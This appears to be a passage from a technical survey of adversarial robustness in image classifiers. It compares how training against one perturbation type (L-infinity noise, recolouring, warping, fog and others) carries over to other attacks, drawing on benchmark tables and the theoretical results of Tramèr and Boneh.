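| Training | Clean images | Recolouring | Noise | Recolouring and noise | Recolouring, warping and noise |
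|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| L-infinity noise, TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Recolouring and noise | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All three attacks | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

L-infinity training protects against recolouring better than training on recolouring does, so the transfer gap is negative (−4.8 points). The recolouring-trained network is poorly protected against noise, with only 5.7% accuracy.

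Laidlaw and Feizi think robustness carries over because both attacks change pixels in place, whereas warping moves content between pixels. The size limit probably matters too. A recolouring that changes every colour value by at most 8 levels is also a valid L-infinity attack, and the recolouring attack discussed here can change values by only about three times as much. The hue shifts that reduced the Mądry model to 8.4% accuracy can change colours ten times as much as that recolouring attack.

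The negative gap may also mean that the recolouring-trained network is a poor reference. The network trained on recolouring and noise together was less robust to recolouring than networks trained on either one alone, which suggests that this training method did not work well. A better method might make the gap positive.

The L-infinity-trained network's accuracy under recolouring also depended on the colour space the attack used. It was 50.6% in CIELUV and 74.9% with red, green and blue values. Converting every picture to greyscale first did not protect an ordinary network, because the attack changes brightness as well as colour. That network's accuracy under recolouring was 4.1%.

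### Why adding noise to a recolouring does so much damage

The L-infinity-trained network has 50.6% accuracy under recolouring and 30.6% under noise, but only 8.9% when the attacker uses both. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that an attacker who combines the two can produce images that neither attack can produce alone.

An attacker who combines recolouring with noise can produce images that neither method can produce alone. Suppose a grey image has two pixels, both with a brightness of 200. Noise can change each pixel by up to 8 levels, and recolouring can darken the whole image by up to 10%. The combined attacker darkens both pixels to 180 and then raises the first to 188. Noise alone cannot do this because the second pixel has moved by 20 levels, and recolouring alone cannot because it would leave the two pixels equal.

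Adding noise to a recoloured image need not make it look worse to people. Laidlaw and Feizi measured visible distortion with LPIPS, a score that compares how a neural network represents two images and correlates with human judgements. Adding noise made the recolouring attack much stronger but raised the LPIPS score only slightly, and sometimes lowered it.

Even the network trained on all three attacks has only 3.6% accuracy against the combination, 1.4 percentage points more than the L-infinity-trained network.

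### Snow, pixelation and six other effects on ImageNet

The ImageNet-UA benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues tests a wider range of bounded changes. Each attack is a function A that takes an image x and a set of controls δ, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and produces the altered image:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta) \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

PGD adjusts the controls instead of the pixels, and the size limit applies to the controls. A small change to them can therefore change many pixels by a large amount.

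The table compares three versions of ResNet-50 at the medium attack size. One was trained normally, one on L-infinity noise of 8/255, and one on L2 noise with a radius of 5. The last column shows how often people who were shown images from a 200-class subset chose the right label from a list.

| Attack | What it does | Ordinary | L-infinity | L2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 95.4 |
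| Wood | Overlays wavy rings like wood grain | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 91.4 |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes of varying brightness | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 90.0 |
| Glitch | Greys the image and shifts colours within horizontal bars | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 80.2 |
| Elastic | Warps the image smoothly | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 92.0 |
| JPEG | Alters the numbers that encode a compressed image | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 93.4 |
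| Pixel | Averages the colour within square blocks | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 92.6 |
| Gabor | Covers the image with striped noise | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 93.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 93.0 |
| **Mean of the eight attacks (UA2)** | – | **1.6** | **10.0** | **13.9** | **91** |

L-infinity training raises mean accuracy across the attacks by 8.4 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 21.6 points. It helps most against Wood, Snow and Glitch, where accuracy rises by 14 to 18 points. Against Gabor and Kaleidoscope, accuracy rises by less than one point, although people recognise about 93% of those images.

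The L2-trained network has a higher mean than the L-infinity-trained one only because it does much better against the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity-trained network averages 10.4% and the L2-trained one 10.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger starting point because of its higher mean, but the results do not show that it generally works better against new attacks.

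Doubling the L-infinity training radius from 4/255 to 8/255 raises mean accuracy under attack only from 7.9% to 10.0%, and it lowers clean accuracy from 63.9% to 54.5%. CutMix, which trains an ordinary network on images with patches pasted in from other images, reaches a mean of 6.1% without adversarial training, with a clean accuracy of 78.6%. It outperforms L-infinity training against the Elastic, Pixel and Gabor attacks.

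L-infinity training helps much more on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, a wide ResNet's mean accuracy rises from 7.4% with ordinary training to 39.8% with L-infinity training, while clean accuracy falls from 95.8% to 86.5%. These means are not directly comparable with those from the 1,000-class version, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and some of the attack sizes differ.

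Neither version of the benchmark has reference models trained on the eight attacks, so we cannot calculate transfer gaps.

### The same effects without an attacker

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with the controls set at random rather than chosen to fool the classifier, which is closer to bad weather or a faulty camera. In this test, the ordinary ResNet-50 averages 55.2% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one only 40.6%.

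Most of this difference comes from the L-infinity-trained network's lower accuracy on clean images, which is 54.5% compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Both networks keep roughly three quarters of their clean accuracy. The L-infinity-trained network also makes more errors than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C, a standard set of images with common defects, such as blur and fog, that can occur without an attacker.

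### Editing the content of a photograph

Semantic edits are harder to limit because no single measure captures the size of the change when an image generator alters a background or redraws an object. Many recent attacks use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. The attacker alters the model's internal representation of a photograph and then turns it back into a picture.

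*SCOOTER* tested three of these attacks and three colour attacks on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L-infinity radius of 4/255. It was the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard at the time. Each attack tried to alter 2,966 photographs that the network had classified correctly. People then rated altered and real images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

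| Attack | What it changes | Success rate | Rating, altered | Rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation of the whole image | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colours, using a colourisation network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours of separate regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Content, using a diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
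| AdvPP | Content, using a diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Content, using a diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

The strongest attack, Natural Color Fool, recolours each region of a photograph with colours common for that kind of region in a large image collection. It fools the network on 92.2% of images, but people find its changes the most obvious. The least noticeable attack, AdvPP, succeeds least often. The best diffusion attack succeeds on a little under half of the images.

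SemanticAdv is the hue and saturation attack that Hosseini and Poovendran used. It fooled the Mądry model on about 90% of the CIFAR-10 images that the model had classified correctly, but in *SCOOTER* it succeeded on only 14.2% of images. One possible reason is that the photographs there were unusually easy, since each had to show a single object and the network had to classify it with high confidence.

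These success rates may be too high for some attacks. Raters judged whether an image looked altered but did not name what it showed. ACA in particular produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, so some may no longer fit the original label. The study also did not run the attacks directly on an ordinary ResNet-50, so it does not show how much the L-infinity training helped.

Some attacks use a diffusion process without editing the image's content. *AdvAD* (2025) reports an average success rate of 75.3% against robust models. Because its changes are small and hard to see, this result is evidence about noise rather than semantic edits.

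### When there is no original image

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples without reference to an original image. The attacker can submit any picture, and it counts as an adversarial example if it clearly shows one class but the classifier confidently assigns it another.

An attacker who adds faint noise to a photograph of a cat can assume that the label is still "cat". A new picture has no known label, so people have to label it. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with only two classes, birds and bicycles, because people can reliably tell them apart in almost any picture. Several judges label each submission as a bird, a bicycle or ambiguous, and the submission counts only if they all choose bird or all choose bicycle.

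The classifier can decline to answer, as long as it correctly labels at least 80% of a set of ordinary test images. But one confident mistake on a valid image from the attackers breaks the defence. To win the main prize, a defence has to survive for 90 days against attackers who have its full code and weights.

### Searching an image generator for mistakes

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) found such images automatically using a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones. The generator g takes a class and a list of random numbers, called the latent code z, and produces a picture of that class. Changing the code changes the picture, for example by making a 3 thinner or more slanted.

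The attack works as follows.

1. It picks a true class y<sub>s</sub>, a wrong class y<sub>t</sub> and a random starting code z<sup>0</sup>.
2. It adjusts the code step by step so that the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class.
3. If the classifier gives the wrong class at the end, the attack keeps the picture. Otherwise, it starts again from a new code.

In step 2, it minimises

$$-\log f\left(y_t\mid g(z,y_s)\right)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left(|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\right)-\lambda_2\log c\left(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)\right)$$

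The first term rewards fooling the target classifier f. The second keeps each of the m numbers in the code close to its starting value, so that different starts give different pictures. The third uses another classifier, c, to check that the picture still resembles the true class. Song and colleagues left out the third term for the MNIST network in the table below.

Five online workers then labelled each picture, and the majority vote set its label. This procedure labelled 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly. The table shows the results against three L-infinity-trained networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains celebrity faces that the network labels as male or female.

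| Network | Accuracy on clean images | PGD success rate | Generated images | Generated images with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry model, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The success rates for PGD and for generated images measure different things. PGD's success rate is the share of test images on which it makes the network err. The network misclassifies all the generated images, because the attack runs until it does, so their success rate is the share that people label as the intended class. The 85.2% for MNIST therefore means that an attacker can produce digits that the Mądry model misclassifies and that people usually read as intended. It is not the model's error rate on generated digits.

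The labels are also less certain than they would be under the contest's rule. All five workers agreed on only about half of the pictures, so a rule requiring unanimity would reject many of them.

Proofs of L-infinity robustness do not help against this attack. Song and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that came with a proof that L-infinity changes of up to 0.1 could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. People gave the intended label to 88.8% of the generated digits that fooled this network. The proof is still correct because it does not cover the generated digits.

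Larger noise can also defeat networks with a guarantee, but the result looks less natural. Against another such network, PGD needed a radius of 0.31 to match the generator's success rate. When people saw an attacked digit beside a real one, they picked out the PGD digit 92.9% of the time and the generated digit 76.8% of the time.

The mistakes are mostly specific to the network under attack. Song and colleagues tested other networks on the generated digits that had fooled the Mądry model but that people had labelled as intended. An ordinary ResNet classified 92.7% of them correctly, and an L-infinity-trained ResNet classified 93.7% correctly. The digits are therefore not unusually hard to read. Each network seems to have its own weaknesses, which L-infinity training does not remove.

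Training on the generated images stops this attack, according to *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019). The generator is fixed, so the classifier can learn to handle its images. The same paper describes an attack that trains the generator to fool the target classifier. This attack succeeds about 80% of the time, and adversarial training fails to stop it because the generator can learn to produce new kinds of images.

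## Which perturbation types share robustness?

Robustness carries over most easily between different kinds of noise. A classifier trained on L2 noise also resists L-infinity noise and changes to an image's JPEG code, and it resists L1 noise better than an L-infinity-trained classifier does. However, training on strong warps lowers accuracy under every kind of noise, and only training on fog protects well against fog.

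### Training on each attack and testing on all of them

The best evidence comes from two studies in which Kang and colleagues trained networks against different attacks, then tested each network against all of them. The results form a grid in which each network's row shows how far its training carries over to other attacks, and each attack's column shows which kinds of training help against it.

In May 2019, Kang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against 32 attacks of five types: L-infinity, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic warping. Their August 2019 study, which they later revised, added fog, snow and Gabor noise, and compared 48 models under eight types of attack.

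In both studies, the attacker has a harder task than in most of the tests described so far. It picks one of the 99 wrong classes at random and tries to make the network choose it. Accuracies in these grids are therefore higher than they would be if the attacker could aim for any mistake. Comparisons within a grid are still fair, because every network faces the same task.

During training, the attack size varies at random between zero and a maximum. The attacks therefore average 4 levels for a network trained with a maximum of 8.

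### L2 training reaches further than L-infinity training

In the May study, Kang and colleagues compared five L2-trained networks with five L-infinity-trained ones. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate under L-infinity attacks but more accurate under all the other attacks, including L1 noise, JPEG noise and warping.

The table shows the perturbation sizes used in training, on the 0–255 scale. The third column gives the change to each value if an L2 attacker spreads the budget evenly over all 150,528 values of an image. The last two columns give the best accuracies that networks trained on these attacks reached against them in the August study, which indicate how hard the attacks are to resist.

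| L-infinity size | L2 size | L2 budget spread evenly | Best accuracy, L-infinity | Best accuracy, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.8 levels | 84.6 | 83.5 |
| 2 | 600 | 1.5 levels | 82.1 | 79.6 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 3.1 levels | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 6.2 levels | 66.9 | 59.1 |
| 16 | 4,800 | 12.4 levels | 40.1 | 19.9 |

In every row, the L2 attacker can change all the values by about three quarters as much as the L-infinity attacker can, or change a few values by much more. This helps explain why training on L2 attacks loses little robustness to L-infinity noise.

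The L2 attack is also the harder one in every row, so the L2-trained networks may have done better because their training was tougher, and L-infinity training at a larger size might have done as well. Kang and colleagues provide partial evidence against this explanation. On the stronger half of the attacks, their network trained on L2 noise of size 4,800 matched or beat the L-infinity-trained networks, even with the best L-infinity training size chosen separately for each attack.

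The loss of robustness to L-infinity noise is small only at some radii. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, an L2 perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each pixel much less than the L-infinity limit allows, and the loss from L2 training is larger. Croce and Hein's small L2-trained networks scored about 21 points below L-infinity-trained ones under L-infinity attacks.

### More L-infinity training can reduce robustness to other attacks

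The August study summarises each row of the grid with UAR, on which 100 means that a model does as well as one trained on the attack, and mUAR, the mean over L1, JPEG, elastic, fog, snow and Gabor attacks. Kang and colleagues report these scores:

| Training | UAR under L-infinity noise | mUAR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, size 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
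| L2, best model | – | 50.7 |

L-infinity training at size 8 triples the mUAR of an ordinary network, so its protection carries over to some extent. Raising the training size to 32 increases robustness to L-infinity noise by 5.5 points but lowers average robustness to the six other attacks by 10.4 points. A developer who tested only L-infinity noise would choose the size-32 model, even though it is less robust on average to the other six attacks.

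The harm from L-infinity training is easiest to see with L1 noise. In OpenAI's summary of the study, Kang and colleagues plot the accuracy of L-infinity-trained networks under one L-infinity attack and one L1 attack. As the perturbation size used in training grows from zero, both accuracies rise at first, but beyond a certain size accuracy under the L1 attack falls while accuracy under the L-infinity attack stays roughly level. Accuracy under the L-infinity attack peaks at a training perturbation size of 8, which is already enough to withstand that attack, and training with larger perturbations mainly lowers accuracy on clean images.

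The best L2-trained model scores 8.5 points higher in mUAR than the model trained against L-infinity perturbations of size 8. Two of the six attacks, L1 and JPEG, are close relatives of L2 noise, and a lead of about 26 points on each would produce the whole difference, so the result does not prove that L2 training helps against all six. A lead of that size is plausible, since Kaufmann and colleagues' L2-trained network had a higher average because of a 33-point lead under the JPEG attack.

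L2 training is therefore clearly the better choice for a developer who expects L1 or JPEG noise. It has at most a small advantage against warping and may have none against snow and other overlays.

### Transfer often works in only one direction

If training on one attack helps against another, the reverse need not be true. Kang and colleagues give scores for networks trained on L1 noise and on elastic warps at three sizes each:

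| Training | UAR under L-infinity noise | UAR under the attack used in training |
|---|---|---|
| L1, size 76,500 | 50 | 70 |
| L1, size 153,000 | 54 | 81 |
| L1, size 306,000 | 59 | 87 |
| Elastic, size 2 | 37 | 68 |
| Elastic, size 4 | 36 | 81 |
| Elastic, size 8 | 31 | 91 |

Stronger L1 training also makes the network more robust to L-infinity noise. At the largest size in the table, the L1-trained network reaches a UAR of 59 against L-infinity noise, about 70% of what L-infinity training at size 8 achieves. But strong L-infinity training reduces robustness to L1 noise. The same imbalance appears in Croce and Hein's small CIFAR-10 networks. Under L-infinity attacks, the L1-trained networks scored 26 points below the L-infinity-trained ones, while under L1 attacks the L-infinity-trained networks scored 53 points below the L1-trained ones.

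Elastic training shows the opposite pattern from L1 training. It raises the network's UAR under warping from 68 to 91 but lowers its UAR under L-infinity noise from 37 to 31. In the May study, elastic training at size 4 or more also lowered accuracy under L1, L2 and JPEG noise. Training on noise, however, gives some protection against mild warps. Robustness therefore transfers mostly from noise to warping, and the transfer weakens as the warps get larger.

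### Fog is easy to learn but hard to learn from anything else

The fog attack lays a cloudy white layer over the picture. An ordinary fog effect builds this layer with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts with a few points and repeatedly fills the gaps between them with averages plus random offsets. The attack uses gradients to choose the offsets instead, so that the thick and thin patches fall where they most disrupt the classifier.

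A network trained on fog classifies foggy images well. Quadrupling the fog size from 2,048 to 8,192 lowers the best accuracy only from 68.4% to 64.7%, while quadrupling the size of the JPEG attack from 0.5 to 2 lowers the best accuracy from 72.8% to 1.1%.

Kang and colleagues found that training on other attacks never gave a high UAR under fog. L2 training helped against every attack in the August study except fog. Fog is thus the clearest case in which low robustness comes from a lack of training on the attack rather than from an attack too strong to resist. People can usually recognise an object through a patchy haze.

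### Similar scores do not imply transfer

Kang and colleagues also measured whether models that resist one attack tend to resist another. For each pair of attacks, they took the models trained on neither and calculated the correlation between their UAR scores. Three results stand out:

- Scores under L1, L2 and L-infinity noise are highly correlated.
- Scores under fog, snow and Gabor noise are also correlated with one another, although the three effects look very different.
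- Scores under elastic warping and fog have low correlations with each other and with scores under the three Lp attacks.

Researchers can use these correlations to identify redundant tests. If a defence is unrelated to Lp noise, testing it on all three norms reveals little more than testing it on one. The first version of the study therefore recommended starting with four attacks: L1 noise, a version of the JPEG attack, elastic warping and fog.

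The correlations are much weaker evidence of how training on one attack affects robustness to another. L1 and L-infinity scores are correlated among models trained on neither attack, but strong L-infinity training raises the L-infinity score and lowers the L1 score. Fog and snow scores are correlated too, but training on snow does not produce a high score under fog. The correlations in the first version also rest on only seven defences per pair, few enough that one unusual defence could change the result.

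Robustness can fail to carry over even between two versions of the same effect. Kang and colleagues tested their networks on images with 19 common defects, such as blur and JPEG compression, that were not optimised to fool a network. Training on stronger JPEG attacks made networks more robust to those attacks but less accurate on ordinary JPEG-compressed images. They were still more accurate on these images than networks with standard training. Strong training on elastic attacks also began to lower accuracy on randomly warped images. This is probably because random defects are milder than attacks, so the extra robustness no longer makes up for the lower accuracy on clean images.

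### A table of families

The table below brings these results together with those of earlier sections. It sorts the attacks into five families: Lp noise, compression noise (the JPEG attacks), warping, overlays and weather, and colour. The grades have the following meanings:

- **Strong:** the model does almost as well as one trained on the tested attack, or better.
- **Partial:** the model does clearly better than one with ordinary training but falls well short of one trained on the attack, where such a model exists.
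- **Absent:** the training makes little or no difference.
- **Negative:** stronger training lowers accuracy under the tested attack.

| Trained on | Tested on | Transfer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 noise | L-infinity noise | Strong on ImageNet, partial on CIFAR-10 | Kang and colleagues, May 2019; Croce and Hein |
| L-infinity noise | L2 noise | Strong on CIFAR-10, absent on MNIST | Croce and Hein; Tramèr and Boneh |
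| L1 noise | L-infinity noise | Partial | Kang and colleagues, August 2019 |
| L-infinity noise | L1 noise | Partial at small training sizes, negative at large ones | Kang and colleagues, August 2019 |
| Lp noise | Compression noise | Partial, and much better from L2 than from L-infinity | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| Lp noise | Warping | Partial for smooth warps, absent or negative for rotations | Kaufmann and colleagues; Engstrom and colleagues |
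| Lp noise | Overlays and weather | Partial for snow, absent for polygons and (from L2) for fog | Kaufmann and colleagues; Kang and colleagues, August 2019 |
| L-infinity noise | Colour | Strong for mild recolouring, almost absent for free hue shifts | Laidlaw and Feizi; Hosseini and Poovendran |
| Compression noise | Warping | Partial for mild warps | Kang and colleagues, May 2019 |
| Compression noise | Fog | At most partial | Kang and colleagues, August 2019 |
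| Strong warping | Lp noise and compression noise | Negative | Kang and colleagues, May 2019 |
| Warping | Fog | At most partial | Kang and colleagues, August 2019 |
| Colour | L-infinity noise | Almost absent | Laidlaw and Feizi |
| Warping | Colour | Unclear | Dai and colleagues give indirect evidence |
| Compression noise or weather | Colour | Unknown | Neither Kang study includes a colour attack |

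The families are a rough guide, because robustness can vary as much within a family as between families. An L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model does better under mild recolouring than under L1 noise, even though L1 noise is in the same family as its training attack. Smooth warps and rotations both move image content, but L-infinity training helps against smooth warps and does almost nothing against rotations. The size of a change often matters as much as its type, because small warps and mild recolourings resemble L-infinity noise and stronger ones do not.

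### Testing the families on MultiRobustBench

All the Kang results above come from ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. MultiRobustBench (Dai and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial check, since it covers CIFAR-10 and includes colour attacks. It tests 16 published models under L1, L2, L-infinity, elastic, recolouring and flow attacks, two kinds of JPEG attack, and an attack limited by LPIPS, the measure of visible distortion. The flow attack is the smooth warping method of Xiao and colleagues. Scores are competitiveness ratios, where 100 means that a model matches a small network trained on the attack.

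Two of the models allow a fairly clean comparison of L2 and L-infinity training, because both are WideResNet-28-10 networks trained by the same method, one on L2 noise and the other on L-infinity noise. The L2-trained model ranks second on average, with a ratio of 65.44, and the L-infinity-trained model ranks seventh. The top model, at 67.76, was trained on all three norms with extra data. The L2-trained model also ranks above one trained on all three norms without extra data, which scores 63.54. These results agree with the Kang studies' finding that L2 training carries over more widely.

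Another measure points the same way but is less reliable. The stability constant compares attacks that a model met in training with other attacks of nearly equal difficulty, and finds the steepest change in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{SC}=\max_{P_1,\,P_2}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

Here P₁ is an attack from training, P₂ is any attack in the benchmark, and s measures an attack's difficulty as the error rate of a small network trained on it. The maximum covers only pairs whose difficulty differs by at most three percentage points. A low constant means accuracy changes little when the attacker switches to a similarly difficult attack. Dai and colleagues report constants of 1,801 to 2,310 for four L-infinity-trained models and 458 to 1,110 for four L2-trained models that use the same four training methods. But the MultiRobustBench website advises comparing stability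 constants only between models with the same training attacks. Different training attacks give different choices of P₁, so the maximum covers different pairs.

Across the 16 CIFAR-10 models, the elastic and flow warping attacks were generally the hardest to resist. The best average ratio for any model was 38.48 under the elastic attack and 50.35 under the flow attack. No model in the benchmark had trained on either attack, so these low scores confirm that robustness to noise carries over poorly to warping.

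The L-infinity-trained WideResNet had the best elastic score, which conflicts with the May 2019 study, where Kang and colleagues found L2 training better against warps. The radii may explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained model learned to withstand dense changes more than three times as large as an L2 attacker can make, and small warps cause dense changes. On ImageNet, the training sizes were much closer. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the radii on one dataset.

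Every model did worse than random guessing on its worst attack. The highest worst-case ratio was 3.30. For a network trained on L-infinity noise, this ratio fell quickly during the first 50 passes through the training images, then stayed flat. Dai and colleagues point out that an untrained network guesses at random, so it gets about 10% of CIFAR-10 images right even under the worst attack. Training makes the network more accurate on average but also introduces weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

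### Which attacks respond alike to changes in the model

Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks, varying one feature at a time. If two attacks belong to the same family, a change that helps against one should usually help against the other. For ResNets trained on LPIPS-limited attacks, the team reports results for each attack separately, using the worst ratio over that attack's 20 sizes.

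| Attack | Adding a million synthetic training images | Using a larger ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 and L-infinity noise | Better | Worse |
| JPEG attacks | Better | Worse |
| LPIPS-limited attack | Better | Worse |
| Elastic warping | No improvement | Worse |
| Flow attack | Much worse | Better |
| Recolouring | Much worse | Better |

The noise and JPEG attacks respond alike, as the table of families would suggest, but the two warping attacks do not. Elastic warping responds to network size as noise does, while the flow attack responds like recolouring. As these networks trained for longer, their scores improved under most of the attacks but fell under elastic warps. The curves hardly changed when Dai and colleagues added elastic warps to the training.

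The link between recolouring and the flow attack is hard to reconcile with Laidlaw and Feizi's finding that L-infinity training protects well against recolouring. The results could both hold, because Laidlaw and Feizi changed the training attack, while Dai and colleagues kept it the same and changed the network or the data. The link between the two attacks may also arise because both search for a smooth function and penalise uneven changes, rather than because networks treat colour and position alike.

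### Where the evidence is thin

The dataset matters, since L-infinity training gives good L2 robustness on CIFAR-10 but almost none on MNIST. For compression noise, fog and snow, nearly all the evidence comes from ImageNet. Kang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10 but had difficulty training on larger L1 and L2 perturbations, they suspect because the images were small.

The evidence on architecture is narrower still. Both Kang studies used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and Dai and colleagues used only ResNets in their size experiments. In those experiments, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 had higher average ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whether the training used L-infinity, L2 or LPIPS-limited attacks. Dai and colleagues broke down the results by attack only for LPIPS training, so it is unclear whether the same families would appear in L-infinity-trained networks. Neither team trained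 vision transformers, the architecture of some of the most robust recent models.

Chance is a smaller concern in the Kang studies because the results barely changed when the team retrained part of the grid with different random seeds.

A bigger worry is that the attacks may be too weak. Kang and colleagues are not confident that PGD finds the worst elastic warp, fog, snow or Gabor pattern, since these are harder to search for than noise. They also cite an L-infinity-trained model that seemed robust to L2 noise until researchers ran PGD for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as in the August study. Some of the robustness transfer graded as partial may therefore disappear under better attacks.

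## Why does robustness fail to transfer?

The best-supported explanation is that different attacks damage different features of an image. A feature here is any measurable property that helps predict the label, such as the outline of an ear or the average brightness of a region. L-infinity training favours features that survive a small change to every pixel, but these may not survive a large change to a few pixels or a rotation. Researchers have also pointed to overfitting to the training attack, a bias towards coarse patterns, and a tendency to ignore changes that matter. Each explanation fits part of the evidence, but none shows that the failure is unavoidable on photographs.

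### Different attacks damage different features

Tramèr and Boneh studied the problem on an artificial dataset that is simple enough for proofs. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

The strong feature x<sub>0</sub> usually equals the label. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

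Suppose d is 10,000, η is 0.02 and the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But when y is +1, the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the strong feature or only this sum.

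| Classifier uses | No attack | L1 change of 2 | L-infinity change of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 97.6% | 2.3% |

An L1 attacker can use the whole budget to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but using it on the weak features moves their sum by only 2. An L-infinity attacker can only lower the strong feature from 1 to 0.96, but it can also lower all 10,000 weak features by 0.04 each, which moves their sum by 400, from a mean of 200 to a mean of −200.

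The contrast is much smaller under the L2 norm. Reversing the strong feature takes an L2 change of 2, and reversing all the weak features takes 4 (0.04 × √10,000). This fits the finding that L-infinity training on CIFAR-10 protects much better against L2 noise than against L1 noise.

A classifier could try to combine both kinds of feature, but Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 shows that this does not help. For every classifier f, the average error under the two attacks is at least one half:

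$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[R(f;\,\ell_\infty\le 2\eta)+R(f;\,\ell_1\le 2)\right]\ge\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here R is the error rate under attack. A classifier that always answers +1 does equally well. The proof compares two altered inputs:

1. For an input with the label +1, the L-infinity attacker lowers every weak feature by 2η. The weak features now look like those of class −1, while the strong feature still points to +1.
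2. For an input with the label −1, the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature, so that it points to +1. The weak features still look like those of class −1.

These altered inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes swapped. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and stronger attacks can only lower the total.

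### The same conflict with rotations and shifts

For Theorem 2, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary a little around the label. The weak features are interchangeable, so a rotation or shift matters only because it moves the strong feature. They simplify the attack to swapping the strong feature with the value at one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

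A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but L-infinity noise reverses that sum. If it relies on the strong feature instead, the attacker can swap in a weak feature that happens to have a misleading value. The strong feature is then hard to find, because its value looks ordinary among dozens of noisy ones. The result looks almost exactly like an input whose strong feature pointed to the wrong class from the start, so the argument from Theorem 1 applies again. The average error is at least

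$$\tfrac{1}{2}-O\!\left(1/\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where the last term reflects the slight traces that the swap leaves. With 49 positions and at least 200 weak features, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against L-infinity noise, and another can do so against shifts. But any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two.

An attacker who uses both methods on the same input is even harder to resist. Rowe and colleagues proved that on nearly the same artificial data, no linear classifier beats chance against an attacker who moves the strong feature and then adds noise. They note that deep networks might do better.

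### How far the theorems reach

The conflict depends on the sizes of the attacks. In the example with 10,000 weak features, suppose the L-infinity radius is 0.03 instead of 0.04, and the L1 radius is 3 instead of 2. Tramèr and Boneh show that one non-linear classifier can then label at least 65% of inputs correctly whichever attack is used. It uses the sign of the strong feature but not its magnitude, which limits how much an L1 attacker can gain by changing that feature. An attacker who combines the two methods can still reduce every classifier to chance by setting the strong feature to zero and shifting the weak features until their means are also zero.

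Tramèr and Boneh also warn that their data are much simpler than real images, so the theorems do not necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. A photograph contains many features of varying strength, and some may be robust to several kinds of attack. They hypothesize only that today's networks rely on superficial statistics that share some properties with the artificial data.

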